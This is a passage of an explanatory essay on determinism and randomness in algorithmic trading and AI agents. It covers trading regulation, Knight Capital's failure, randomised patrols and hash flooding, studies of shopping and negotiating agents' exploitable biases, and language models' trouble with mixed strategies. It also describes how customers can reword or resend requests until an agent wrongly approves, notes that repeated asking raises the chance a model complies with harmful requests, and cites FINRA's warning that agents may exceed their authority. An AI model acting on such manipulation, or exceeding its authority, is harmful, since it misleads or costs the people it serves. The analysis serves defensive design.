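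The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must therefore know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. The trader in charge and a separate risk-control function monitor trading in real time, and alerts must appear within five seconds. Every year the firm checks whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Senior management must approve the annual report on the firm's algorithms and controls.

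### What the order records contain

High-frequency traders use programs that send and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Under the EU regulation, they must record each order immediately after submitting it and keep the record for five years. The section of the form on the decision to trade has 28 fields, including the security, the price, the quantity, the time to the microsecond, and a code for the person or algorithm responsible. None of these fields records a random seed or the market data the algorithm had read. A supervisor can use this record to tell which algorithm decided on an order and when, but not to rerun the decision.

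The regulation requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to "read, replay and analyse" past orders and trades to look for market manipulation. Replay here means stepping through a record. Rerunning the algorithm on old market data would be of limited use, because its orders affect prices and other traders react to them. Once the rerun departs from the original, the recorded data is no longer valid, and the same is true of an AI agent's stored tool results.

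Firms must also compare their own logs with records from exchanges, brokers and others they deal with. In Khatchadourian's test of incomplete agent logs, only a comparison with a second record caught every missing tool call. Trading firms can make this comparison because a companion regulation, 2017/580, requires EU exchanges to store the details of the orders they receive, including which algorithm was responsible for each order.

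Two firms' logs are hard to compare if their clocks show different times. Suppose one firm sells shares and another firm's algorithm reacts 1 millisecond later. If the second firm's clock is 3 milliseconds behind the first's, the logs will show the reaction before the sale. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/574 limited the error of high-frequency traders' clocks to 100 microseconds.

The United States combines records from the whole market in a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC, the country's securities regulator, ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, to create it in July 2012. The database tracks each stock or option order from the broker who first receives it, through any changes and transfers, to its execution or cancellation. Investigators can use it to reconstruct a day's trading across many firms. It records what happened to each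 order, but not the calculation that produced the order.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The US counterpart to the EU's limits is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls designed to stop erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that would put a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must describe these controls in writing and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. The rule applies the same way however the broker's software arrives at an order.

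Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure to old code in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code was a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had not removed. Power Peg was supposed to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

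In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on August 1. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked.

When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on August 1, they started Power Peg, which kept trading because it could no longer tell when an order was complete. In one attempt to stop the trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

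Each server followed its code, and nothing in the SEC's account involves chance. The same order sent to the eighth server would presumably have set off the same flood of trades again. Someone who didn't know that the servers had different versions could have thought the program was behaving randomly, since it handled similar orders correctly on one server and disastrously on another. Making the software deterministic would not have helped, but the SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the failure.

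#### What the SEC held against the firm

Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any control that could stop orders. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so enforcing the limit automatically could have stopped the program almost at once. Knight relied instead on staff watching a screen that sent no alerts and did not display the limits. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

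The SEC also found that Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete. The chief executive had certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when the rule required him to certify that the controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings, the SEC (2013) announced.

In October 2011, Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes. The SEC also criticized the firm's response to that failure as too narrow, because its changes were "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Repeatable software makes it easier to confirm that a known fault is gone. A cap on orders can also limit the damage from faults that nobody has found yet.

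### India's replicable and non-replicable algorithms

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has different rules for trading algorithms depending on whether users can replicate their logic. Its *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) covers algorithms that private investors use through their brokers. It calls an algorithm a white box if its logic is "disclosed and replicable", and a black box if the user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it. The provider of a black box has extra duties.

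| | White box | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | The broker gets the exchange's permission | The same, and the provider must register with SEBI as a research analyst |
| Documents | No research report | A detailed research report on each algorithm |
| If the logic changes | The broker gets approval for the change | The provider registers it as a new algorithm and writes a new report |

Every order from either kind of algorithm carries an identifier supplied by the exchange, and the exchange can switch off any single algorithm. Investors who write their own algorithms must register them only if they send orders faster than a set rate.

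White-box algorithms are also quicker to register. According to the Indian broker Angel One's *NSE Mandates Retail Algo Strategy Registration in New August 2025 Guidelines* (2025), registration takes seven working days for execution algorithms with disclosed logic and ten for standard ones. *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*, by the broker Zerodha, adds that a provider can register a white-box algorithm once and then offer it to any trader. *CFA Soceity India comments on the consulting paper Participation of retail investors* (2025), an investment professionals' association's response to SEBI's draft, warned that the black-box duties would delay new algorithms and create practical difficulties for providers.

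SEBI first planned to apply the framework from August 2025. After brokers asked for more time, SEBI (2025) made it binding on all of them from April 1, 2026.

An algorithm can be deterministic without being replicable in SEBI's sense. Suppose a provider sells a program that buys a share whenever it falls 3% below its 20-day average but keeps the rule secret. The program always responds to the same prices in the same way, yet it is a black box because its users can't see the rule. Now suppose the provider publishes the rule and discloses that the program waits a random number of seconds before buying. Users know the whole logic, but they can't reproduce the exact time of each order without the seed. SEBI's circular doesn't address this case, although its definition of a white box emphasises that users can see and understand the rules.

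A trading agent built on a language model would almost certainly be a black box, even with temperature zero and a batch-invariant server, because its users couldn't see why it made a trade. SEBI allows black boxes but requires a registered analyst to take responsibility for each one and document it. The duty to register again after a change of logic would be demanding for an AI agent if SEBI counted a new model version as such a change, since model providers release new versions often.

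India also restricts what algorithms of every class can do. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange (NSE), states that algorithms may not place market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. Providers' algorithms must also run on the broker's servers, so that the broker keeps control of the risks.

### Auctions that end at a random moment

Exchanges sometimes add randomness on purpose. Many open and close the trading day with an auction, in which they collect orders for a few minutes and then execute as many as possible at a single price. On Xetra, Deutsche Börse's electronic trading system, the collection period ends at a random moment after a minimum time, which the exchange says is meant to prevent price manipulation. The London Stock Exchange also ends its closing auction at a random moment, within a 30-second window.

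If everyone knew exactly when an auction would end, a trader could place a large buy order that he didn't want filled, let it push up the expected price, and withdraw it at the last instant. A random end makes this risky. Suppose the auction is equally likely to end at any point in a 30-second window. A trader who leaves the false order in place for the first 3 seconds has a 10% chance of having to buy the shares, rising to 50% if he leaves it for 15 seconds. He can avoid the risk by cancelling before the window opens, but then honest traders have time to respond.

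The auction remains easy to audit. The exchange records when it ended and which orders were in it, so an investigator can apply the published rules to those orders to check the price. Only the ending time is random, and nobody needs to reproduce it to check the rest. Traders do have to trust the exchange to draw that time fairly.

Trading firms can have a similar reason to be unpredictable. For example, two Norwegian traders worked out how a broker's algorithm set its prices and used that knowledge to make money. The EU regulation and the US market access rule let firms randomise their orders as long as they stay within the limits and do not manipulate the market.

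### What supervisors expect of AI

Recent guidance on AI in trading extends these duties and mostly keeps the same priorities. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says algorithms must be "testable and controllable". It says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

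ESMA expects algorithms to be explainable and holds the firm responsible for explaining how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA's passages on AI do not call for repeatable output. For a firm that uses a language model, explainability would be harder to achieve than repeatability, since reproducing an order doesn't explain it. ESMA also notes that the AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as high-risk, so the Act's logging duty for high-risk systems doesn't cover it.

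Under the briefing, some limits only warn a trader, who may override them. Others are "hard blocks", which traders must not be able to override themselves or evade by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. When a program divides a large order into small ones, ESMA also considers it insufficient to check only the small orders, because each may be acceptable while the total is not. Knight's program sent millions of such small orders. A firm that uses somebody else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

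In the United States, FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published on December 9, 2025, was the first in its annual series to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, warns that an agent may exceed its authority, and that reasoning over many steps can make its results hard to trace or explain. It suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used and when, tracking what agents do, and restricting their actions. It does not suggest that firms be able to reproduce an agent's decisions. The suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses.

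The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones. IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published a report in March 2025 on the uses and risks of AI in capital markets, but such reports don't bind firms.

India's securities regulator, SEBI, is adding rules on AI. In February 2025, it introduced Regulation 16C, which makes regulated firms responsible for the AI tools they use, according to the Indian professional journal *Chartered Secretary* (2026). *SEBI plans guidelines for responsible AI use in trading* (Bulusu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 SEBI's chair promised AI guidelines that would emphasize clear accountability.

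### Why trading is an easier case than general-purpose agents

A trading order is a simple action that names a security, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and usually a price, in a format the exchange's computers can read. It also has to pass through the systems of a firm with access to the exchange, where a program can check a few numbers against their limits. A general-purpose agent might write an email, delete a file or change a booking. An email has no price or quantity to limit, and checking numbers won't reveal that an airline's email promises a discount the airline doesn't offer. An agent that can use a web browser may also have several ways of doing the same thing, so blocking one may not stop it.

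Refund payments are more like orders, since each has an amount and an account. The airline could block any payment above €500, for example. ESMA's warning about split orders would apply too, because the agent could still pay the same customer €500 ten times. The airline would also need a limit on the total.

Trading limits mainly stop a program from doing too much. A trading program that wrongly does nothing usually costs its own firm a profit, but an airline's refund agent that wrongly refuses a refund harms the customer. The refusal would pass every check on price, size and volume because no money moves. To catch it, the airline would need another kind of control, such as a staff review of randomly sampled refusals or a customer's right to have a person reconsider the decision.

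## Predictable agents and the opponents who exploit them

An opponent who knows what an agent will do next can plan around it. Some agents therefore need randomness, such as one that chooses which payments to check for fraud. But the agent has to make each choice with the right probability, and language models rarely manage this without help. Randomness also does little to correct the consistent biases that researchers have found in shopping and negotiating agents. And if a refused customer can ask again, an agent that decides randomly may eventually approve the request.

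### Guarding two accounts

Suppose a company has two bank accounts, A and B, and an agent that can check only one of them for fraud each night. A thief can steal only from the account the agent leaves unchecked. A theft from A costs the company €1,000, and a theft from B costs €3,000.

If the agent follows a fixed rule, the thief can eventually work it out. Always checking A costs the company 3 a night, because the thief takes from B. Always checking B costs 1, because the thief takes from A. Alternating is no better, since the thief can learn that pattern too and take 3 one night and 1 the next. The best fixed rule is therefore to always check B, which loses 1 a night.

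The company can do better with a mixed strategy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action and draws one at random. If the agent checks B with probability q, the average loss per night is

- q × 1 if the thief goes for A, and
- (1 − q) × 3 if he goes for B.

The two are equal when q = 3/4, and both are then 0.75.

| How often the agent checks B | Average loss if the thief goes for A | Average loss if he goes for B | The worse of the two |
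|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Three nights in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nine nights in ten | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The company could publish the figure of three nights in four without helping the thief, as long as he doesn't know which account the agent will check tonight. The probabilities matter, though, because an agent that tossed a fair coin would lose up to 1.5, which is worse than always checking B.

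An agent that uses a secret seed to randomize its choices is still deterministic if the seed counts as an input. The company can reproduce every choice, and could reveal the seed later so others can check them, but an opponent without the seed can't predict the next one.

### The minimax theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every game of this kind has such a solution. His minimax theorem covers two players with exactly opposed interests, each of whom has a limited number of choices. It states that there is a value V such that one player can keep the average loss down to V whatever the opponent does, and the opponent can make sure of winning at least V on average. In symbols, if x is the first player's set of probabilities, y is the second player's, and L(x, y) is the average loss,

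minₓ max_y L(x, y) = max_y minₓ L(x, y) = V.

In the example, V is 0.75. The thief can secure that average by going for A with probability 3/4 each night and B otherwise. If the agent checks B, he gets 1 with probability 3/4. If it checks A, he gets 3 with probability 1/4. Both average 0.75, so the company can't reduce its average loss below that against a thief who plays well.

The theorem depends on opposed interests. Two agents trying to agree on a meeting time both do better if each can predict the other.

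Whether the guarantee is worth having also depends on how much the opponent can find out. If the thief never observes anything and picks an account by tossing a coin, always checking B would cost only 0.5 a night on average, while the mixed strategy would still cost 0.75. Mixing protects the company against a well-informed thief, but against this one it loses the company an extra 0.25 a night.

Finally, the guarantee is an average, so it matters most when the game is repeated. Repetition also gives the thief time to learn a fixed rule. On any single night, the mixed strategy could lose 3, whereas always checking B never loses more than 1. A company that would go bankrupt after one loss of 3 should therefore always check B.

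### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Airport police face the same problem on a larger scale. In *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, Pita, Jain and colleagues point out that a force with limited resources can't cover every place at all times, which lets adversaries observe its patrols and exploit the patterns. Their program, ARMOR, produces randomised schedules. Los Angeles International Airport began using it in August 2007 to place checkpoints on the roads into the airport and route dog patrols inside the terminals (Pita, Jain and colleagues, *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*, 2009).

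ARMOR covers some places more often than others. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later account by the group behind the program, explains that airport safety experts estimated how much an attacker would gain and the airport would lose from a successful attack. They linked these estimates to the number of lives at risk, using data on how many passengers were in each part of the airport at different times of day. The program then used the estimates to calculate how often to cover each place, just as the values 1 and 3 determined how often to check B.

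The calculation assumes that the police choose their probabilities first, and that the attacker watches long enough to learn them before picking the best target. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes legitimate concerns that the assumption doesn't always fit, since some attackers may be unable to watch. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, as with the two accounts, the best probabilities are the same whether or not the attacker can watch. They can differ if the attacker and the police value the targets differently.

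Staff could adjust or override ARMOR's schedule. This is useful if a dog is ill or a road is closed, but regular overrides could create a new pattern for an attacker to notice.

It's hard to tell how much safer the program made the airport, because attacks are so rare that their absence proves little. The police evaluated it internally and kept using it for the next ten years. That is weak evidence of how many attacks it deterred, but it is useful for the question of accountability because it shows that a public body can run and defend a random procedure for a long time.

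### Timber Hill's pricing program

The two Norwegian day traders mentioned earlier made money from a program that responded too predictably. Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, used the program to trade shares on the Oslo Stock Exchange. The program offered to buy shares at one price and sell them at a slightly higher one, and earned the difference. Its weakness, according to the judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012) by Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), was that it moved both prices after each trade in certain shares, however few shares had changed hands.

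The traders, who did not know each other, each found the same way to exploit this:

1. They bought a fairly large block of shares at the program's selling price.
2. They bought several much smaller lots, and after each one the program raised both prices.
3. They sold everything back to the program at its new, higher buying price.

Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each purchase, whatever its size. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then four lots of 10 at 102, 103, 104 and 105, spending 105,140 kroner on 1,040 shares. The program then offers to buy at 104. If it buys all his shares at that price, he receives 108,160 kroner, a profit of 3,020. In the real trades, the program lowered its price as the traders sold, so they received less for the last shares than for the first. The traders also used the method in reverse, selling first and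 buying back at a lower price.

The method worked only in shares that few other people traded, and a whole cycle often took a few minutes. Between November 2007 and March 2008, one trader made about 243,000 kroner before fees from 42 such episodes, and the other about 156,000 from 30. According to the British technology magazine Information Age, one of them told a Norwegian newspaper that the program was easy to read: "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves."

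#### The acquittal

In October 2010 a court in Oslo convicted both traders of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban on manipulation. The majority held, with some doubt, that the traders still shouldn't be punished, because they had traded openly, they were small players who did little harm to the market, and expert witnesses said other traders generally accepted such conduct. The majority also reasoned that a firm might sensibly choose a cheap program and accept that rational opponents would sometimes profit from its flaws. These judges were reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program's fixed pattern.

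The minority thought that the traders had no legitimate reason to create artificial prices and should have told the financial regulator about the flaw. They also argued that a human trader who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop. The program carried on until somebody responsible for it realised what was happening, so the traders were able to continue for months.

A firm that deploys an agent therefore can't count on the courts to protect it from people who learn to predict its agent. But randomness wouldn't have solved Timber Hill's problem either. If the program had raised its prices by a random amount averaging 1 krone, the traders would have made the same profit on average. The program needed a rule that took account of how many shares had changed hands. According to Norges Høyesterett, Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices in the old way.

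### Hash flooding

Programmers have added randomness to some ordinary software because attackers exploited its predictability. Many programs store data in a hash table, which works like a filing cabinet with numbered drawers. A calculation called a hash function turns each item's name into a drawer number, so the program can find the item without searching the whole cabinet. This is fast as long as the items are spread fairly evenly across the drawers.

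If the hash function is fixed and public, an attacker can work out thousands of items that it will assign to the same slot. The program then has to compare each new item with every item already there. Storing 200,000 such items takes about 20 billion comparisons (200,000²/2), enough to keep a server too busy to respond to other users. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) demonstrated this on two versions of the programming language Perl and on two widely used network programs. The attacks needed less bandwidth than a typical dial-up modem provides.

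The usual defence is for the program to choose a new secret random key each time it starts and mix it into the calculation. The attacker can then no longer tell which names will end up together. Lookups still return the same data whatever the key is, so the key affects only how the program arranges items internally and sometimes the order in which it lists them.

A secret key doesn't help if an attacker can discover or get around it. In 2012, speakers at 29C3, a hackers' congress in Germany, presented an attack that recovered the secret key from the programming language Python's new randomised hash function. They also showed sets of names that collided in two other popular functions despite the random key. They proposed a stronger function, SipHash, which Perl and Ruby had already adopted. Its designers, Aumasson and Bernstein, recommend switching to it for hash tables in general.

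The weakness has since returned. In July 2025 the developers of Node.js, a program that runs many web servers, warned that a new version was vulnerable, in a notice circulated by the open-source security project Openwall (2025). A component called V8 had switched to a faster hash function that let attackers create collisions without knowing the key. V8's developers did not consider this a security flaw, but the Node.js project did. An agent that relies on randomness for protection needs similar scrutiny, because its choices can look random and still be predictable to someone who studies them.

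### Shopping agents with steady preferences

Sellers can learn the habits of AI agents that shop for people. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels, then recorded what each agent bought. Their estimates imply that if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose from the top row 77% of the time, GPT-4.1 74% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59%. GPT-4.1 also strongly preferred the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two in the middle. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

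Allouah and colleagues then gave another AI agent the competitors' sales data and asked it to rewrite a product's description. A single round of edits significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. A seller might not keep this advantage for long, because a new model can choose differently. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top.

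These models are now more than a year old, but a later study, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), measured similar weaknesses in terms of price. It gave models a choice between two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers," and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of the choices, but the price increases that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the most effective sentence would be worth about $21 to the seller.

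Some of these sentences contain information a sensible shopper might use, if it is true. Others only reword a fact, for instance by saying that nine in ten buyers keep the product instead of saying that one in ten returns it. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

The models in that study sampled at a temperature of 0.7, but a steady preference still shows in the average over thousands of purchases. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, illustrates this with a simulation in which the shopping agent always chose at random but was more likely to pick products that suited its biases. The simulated online platform and its sellers learned by trial and error which rankings and descriptions earned the most. Consumers' average benefit, measured as quality minus price, fell by 37%.

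The harm depended on which side adapted. When only the sellers adapted and the platform kept ranking products by quality, consumers ended up almost 10% better off, because the better sellers were able to put more effort into their descriptions. When only the platform adapted, consumers were 27% worse off. The simulation used a simple formula in place of a real language model, so these percentages follow from its assumptions. In its robustness tests, the harm disappeared only when Affonso removed the agent's biases.

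### Negotiating agents

Agents that bargain with other agents have habits too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received. This made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product, so a seller could exploit the habit by answering first.

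In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The final deals followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed the agents' own priorities. When only the seller was told what the buyer cared about most, the buyer got a better deal and the seller got a worse one, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer's wishes without asking for enough in return.

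An opponent may need only a few encounters to learn how a particular agent bargains. In *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) trained a program on games between 13 leading language models, then tested it on 91 agents built by students. Using up to 16 earlier games by the same agent, the program predicted whether the agent would accept an offer and what it would propose next. Its predictions were better than those of a large language model that was asked to predict directly from the same games. The study did not measure how much money an opponent could make from such predictions.

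*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to measuring the financial effect. It reports on a mid-sized model that was trained to bargain by being rewarded for good deals. The model captured more than twice the share of the available gain that much larger models did, including a version of GPT-5.4. A company that negotiates through a general-purpose model may therefore face opponents trained specifically to beat such models.

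In most of these cases the company should correct the agent's bias rather than add randomness. An agent that overvalues the first offer could collect several before choosing. For a shopping agent, the company could shuffle the products each time. This is random, but its purpose is to cancel out the agent's bias toward certain positions, which would stop sellers from profiting by paying for a good one.

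### Can a language model play a mixed strategy?

A language model chooses its words at random, so it might seem well suited to playing a mixed strategy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on six current models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are smaller than the companies' best models.

In his main game, one player usually earns more if the two players' choices match, and the other earns more if they differ. In one version, the first player gets $80 if both choose their first option, and $10 or $20 otherwise. The opponent gets $10 if the choices match and $20 if they don't. Even with the $80 prize, the first player's safe strategy is to choose each option half the time, because the opponent's prizes haven't changed. If the first player nearly always chooses the first option in hope of the $80, the opponent can choose the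 second and earn almost $20 a game instead of $15.

When the models reasoned before answering, they went for the big prize in 95% to 99.7% of games at this level. The figure for humans in an earlier experiment was 96%. Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning. In every reply he read from two of the models, the model had calculated the right probabilities and then argued for a single choice. One wrote that in theory it would be flipping a coin, "But since I have to pick one," and picked the big prize.

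#### Following stated probabilities

Foster also removed the strategic problem and told the models what probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier option every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely option in 6 of 960 replies, when it should have done so in about 166. In the two-account example, a model that behaved like this would check B every night even if it were told to check B three nights in four. The thief would take from A, and the company would lose 1, the same as if it had never tried to mix.

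Showing the models their earlier choices brought their totals closer to the requested split but didn't make the choices unpredictable. Five of the six models came close to equal shares when told to choose each of two options half the time, but they did it by switching options on 80% to 99% of turns, so an opponent could usually predict the next choice from the last one.

Other studies suggest that part of the problem comes from later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared versions of the open model Llama 3.1 before and after such training. Asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the later versions strongly favoured 7. The models also played rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always played the move that would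 beat their most likely one. The large original model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%. After Meta's instruction training, it won 17% and lost 67%.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same gap between description and behavior in models that imitate survey respondents. A model could accurately describe how answers should vary across a group of people, but it kept giving the same answer when the researchers asked for one at a time.

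#### Why temperature doesn't fix this

The probabilities in sampling noise come from the model's scores, which depend on its training and the exact prompt. Nobody chose them for the game, so sampling noise isn't a mixed strategy. Raising the temperature pushes the choice between two options towards an even split, as Foster observed. An even split is right in some games, but for the two accounts it would produce the coin-tossing agent that loses up to 1.5.

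If the model scores B higher than A, some temperature would make it choose B on exactly three nights in four. At temperature 1, B's score would have to exceed A's by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3. If the gap were 3, the temperature would have to be about 2.7. But editing the prompt can change the gap, and if the model scores A higher, no temperature will make it choose B more than half the time.

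The reliable solution is to let ordinary software make the random choice. When Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number, all six followed stated probabilities about as closely as a perfect sampler would. In the game, the tool helped only if a model decided to use it. Claude Haiku 5.5 used it almost every time, and opponents could no longer profit reliably. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, used it in only 7% of games with the larger prizes. An opponent who had studied earlier choices by Gemma 4, or by three of the other models, could still earn about 4% to 14% more than against a perfect player. A company that knows the right probabilities should therefore have a program make the random choice and pass it to the agent, rather than let the model decide whether to randomise.

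### Asking again until the answer suits

Randomness can also help an opponent. Suppose the airline's refund agent samples its decisions and wrongly approves a certain kind of request 2% of the time. A customer who asks once will probably fail. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one approval in n tries is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

The chance that at least one try succeeds reaches about 50% after 35 tries and 87% after 100. A refused request takes the customer only a minute or so, and she could have her own agent send the messages. A deterministic agent would refuse the same message every time.

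The minimax theorem doesn't protect the airline here because it limits the average loss per round but not the number of rounds. Even with the best mixed strategy, the company with two accounts loses about 75 over 100 nights if the thief can come back every night. The company needs a way to catch him or lock him out after a failed attempt.

#### Rewording the request

Determinism only stops a customer from getting a different answer by resending the exact same message. A customer who is refused can still reword the message, and each new wording is a new input. If a deterministic agent approved 2% of all possible wordings, the chance that it would approve at least one of 100 independently chosen wordings would be 87%. Real rewordings might do worse because they resemble one another, or better because the customer can learn from each reply which arguments seem to work.

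Small changes to a prompt, such as swapping two lines, can reverse a model's choice. In one version of Foster's game, Gemma 4 answered without reasoning first, and it picked a given option every time the prompt listed it first and never when the prompt listed it second. Each order produced an almost fixed answer even though the model was sampling.

A wording that exploits a deterministic agent works every time, so one customer can post it online and everyone else can use it until the airline notices. The same wording might work only some of the time on a sampling agent, but anyone who keeps trying may get through without any special wording. The airline would probably spot the shared wording more easily than the repeated attempts, since many customers would suddenly send similar messages.

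Either way, the airline can do more by limiting the number of tries. It could treat every message about one order as part of the same request and keep its first decision unless the customer supplies a new fact. It would then need an appeals process, which a person could handle, so that a customer whom the agent wrongly refused isn't stuck with the mistake.

The same arithmetic applies when people ask a model for something harmful. The more times they ask, the more likely the model is to comply at least once, so a safety test that makes each request only once will understate the danger.

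### Which tasks need unpredictability

Unpredictability matters most when an agent chooses what to inspect. Fraud checks, tax audits, security patrols and surprise inspections lose much of their value if people know where the inspector will look. Suppose the airline pays a refund to anyone who sends a medical certificate, and some customers forge one. A forger gains €300 if the certificate isn't checked and loses €700 in penalties if it is. Forgery stops paying once the airline checks more than 30% of certificates at random, since 0.7 × 300 = 0.3 × 700. If the airline checked only certificates that arrived on Mondays, forgers who knew this could avoid the check by sending theirs on another day.

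An agent's predictability matters when opponents can act on advance knowledge of its next move. A trading agent that always splits a large purchase into equal orders reveals what it will do next, so others can buy first and sell to it at a higher price. Some exchanges end auctions at a random moment to keep traders from exploiting a known closing time. Secret keys in hash tables likewise stop attackers from predicting where entries will be stored, although the keys don't change the result that the user sees.

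Most tasks that agents do for companies involve no opponent of this kind. If an agent copies an invoice into a database, converts a currency or books the cheapest flight that meets a traveller's requirements, nobody gains at the company's expense by predicting the result. When an agent applies a published rule, predictability is usually an advantage. Customers who know when a cancelled flight qualifies for a refund can claim what they are owed and avoid pointless requests.

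A single job can include both kinds of task. The airline has a reason to choose at random which certificates to verify, but not to randomize its refund decisions, because random refusals would punish honest customers along with forgers. A few lines of ordinary code can pick the certificates without involving the language model.

Negotiation is harder to classify. An agent buying a car should keep its highest acceptable price secret, but it can do so while following a fixed strategy. Randomness may help if the other side has bargained with the same agent many times and learned when it gives in. In a single negotiation with a stranger, a company would probably gain more from making sure its agent doesn't anchor on the first price it hears than from randomness.

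## Variety of outputs and shared mistakes

Defenders of randomness in AI agents say it lets an agent try several solutions and keep the best one, and that it may keep separate runs from repeating the same mistake. There is good evidence that trying several solutions improves answers, but a repeatable agent can also do this. Randomness does much less to prevent shared mistakes, because runs of one model tend to fail on the same requests. Different companies' models also share many failures.

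### Voting over several answers

The simplest way to use variety is to ask a model the same question several times, with sampling switched on, and keep the most common answer. Researchers call this self-consistency. It suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number or "approve", because a program can count matching answers even if the reasoning differs on every run.

Suppose a model answers a particular yes-or-no question correctly with probability r on each run, and the runs are independent. A vote of n runs, where n is odd, is then correct with probability

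Σ C(n, k) rᵏ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine runs, a model that is right 60% of the time on a question rises to 73%, and one that is right 80% of the time rises to 98%. But a model that is right only 30% of the time falls to 10%.

A vote therefore exaggerates whatever the model tends to do. Suppose the airline's refund agent decides ordinary requests correctly 80% of the time and requests involving illness 30% of the time. A majority vote over nine runs almost eliminates its mistakes on ordinary requests, but raises its error rate on requests involving illness from 70% to about 90%.

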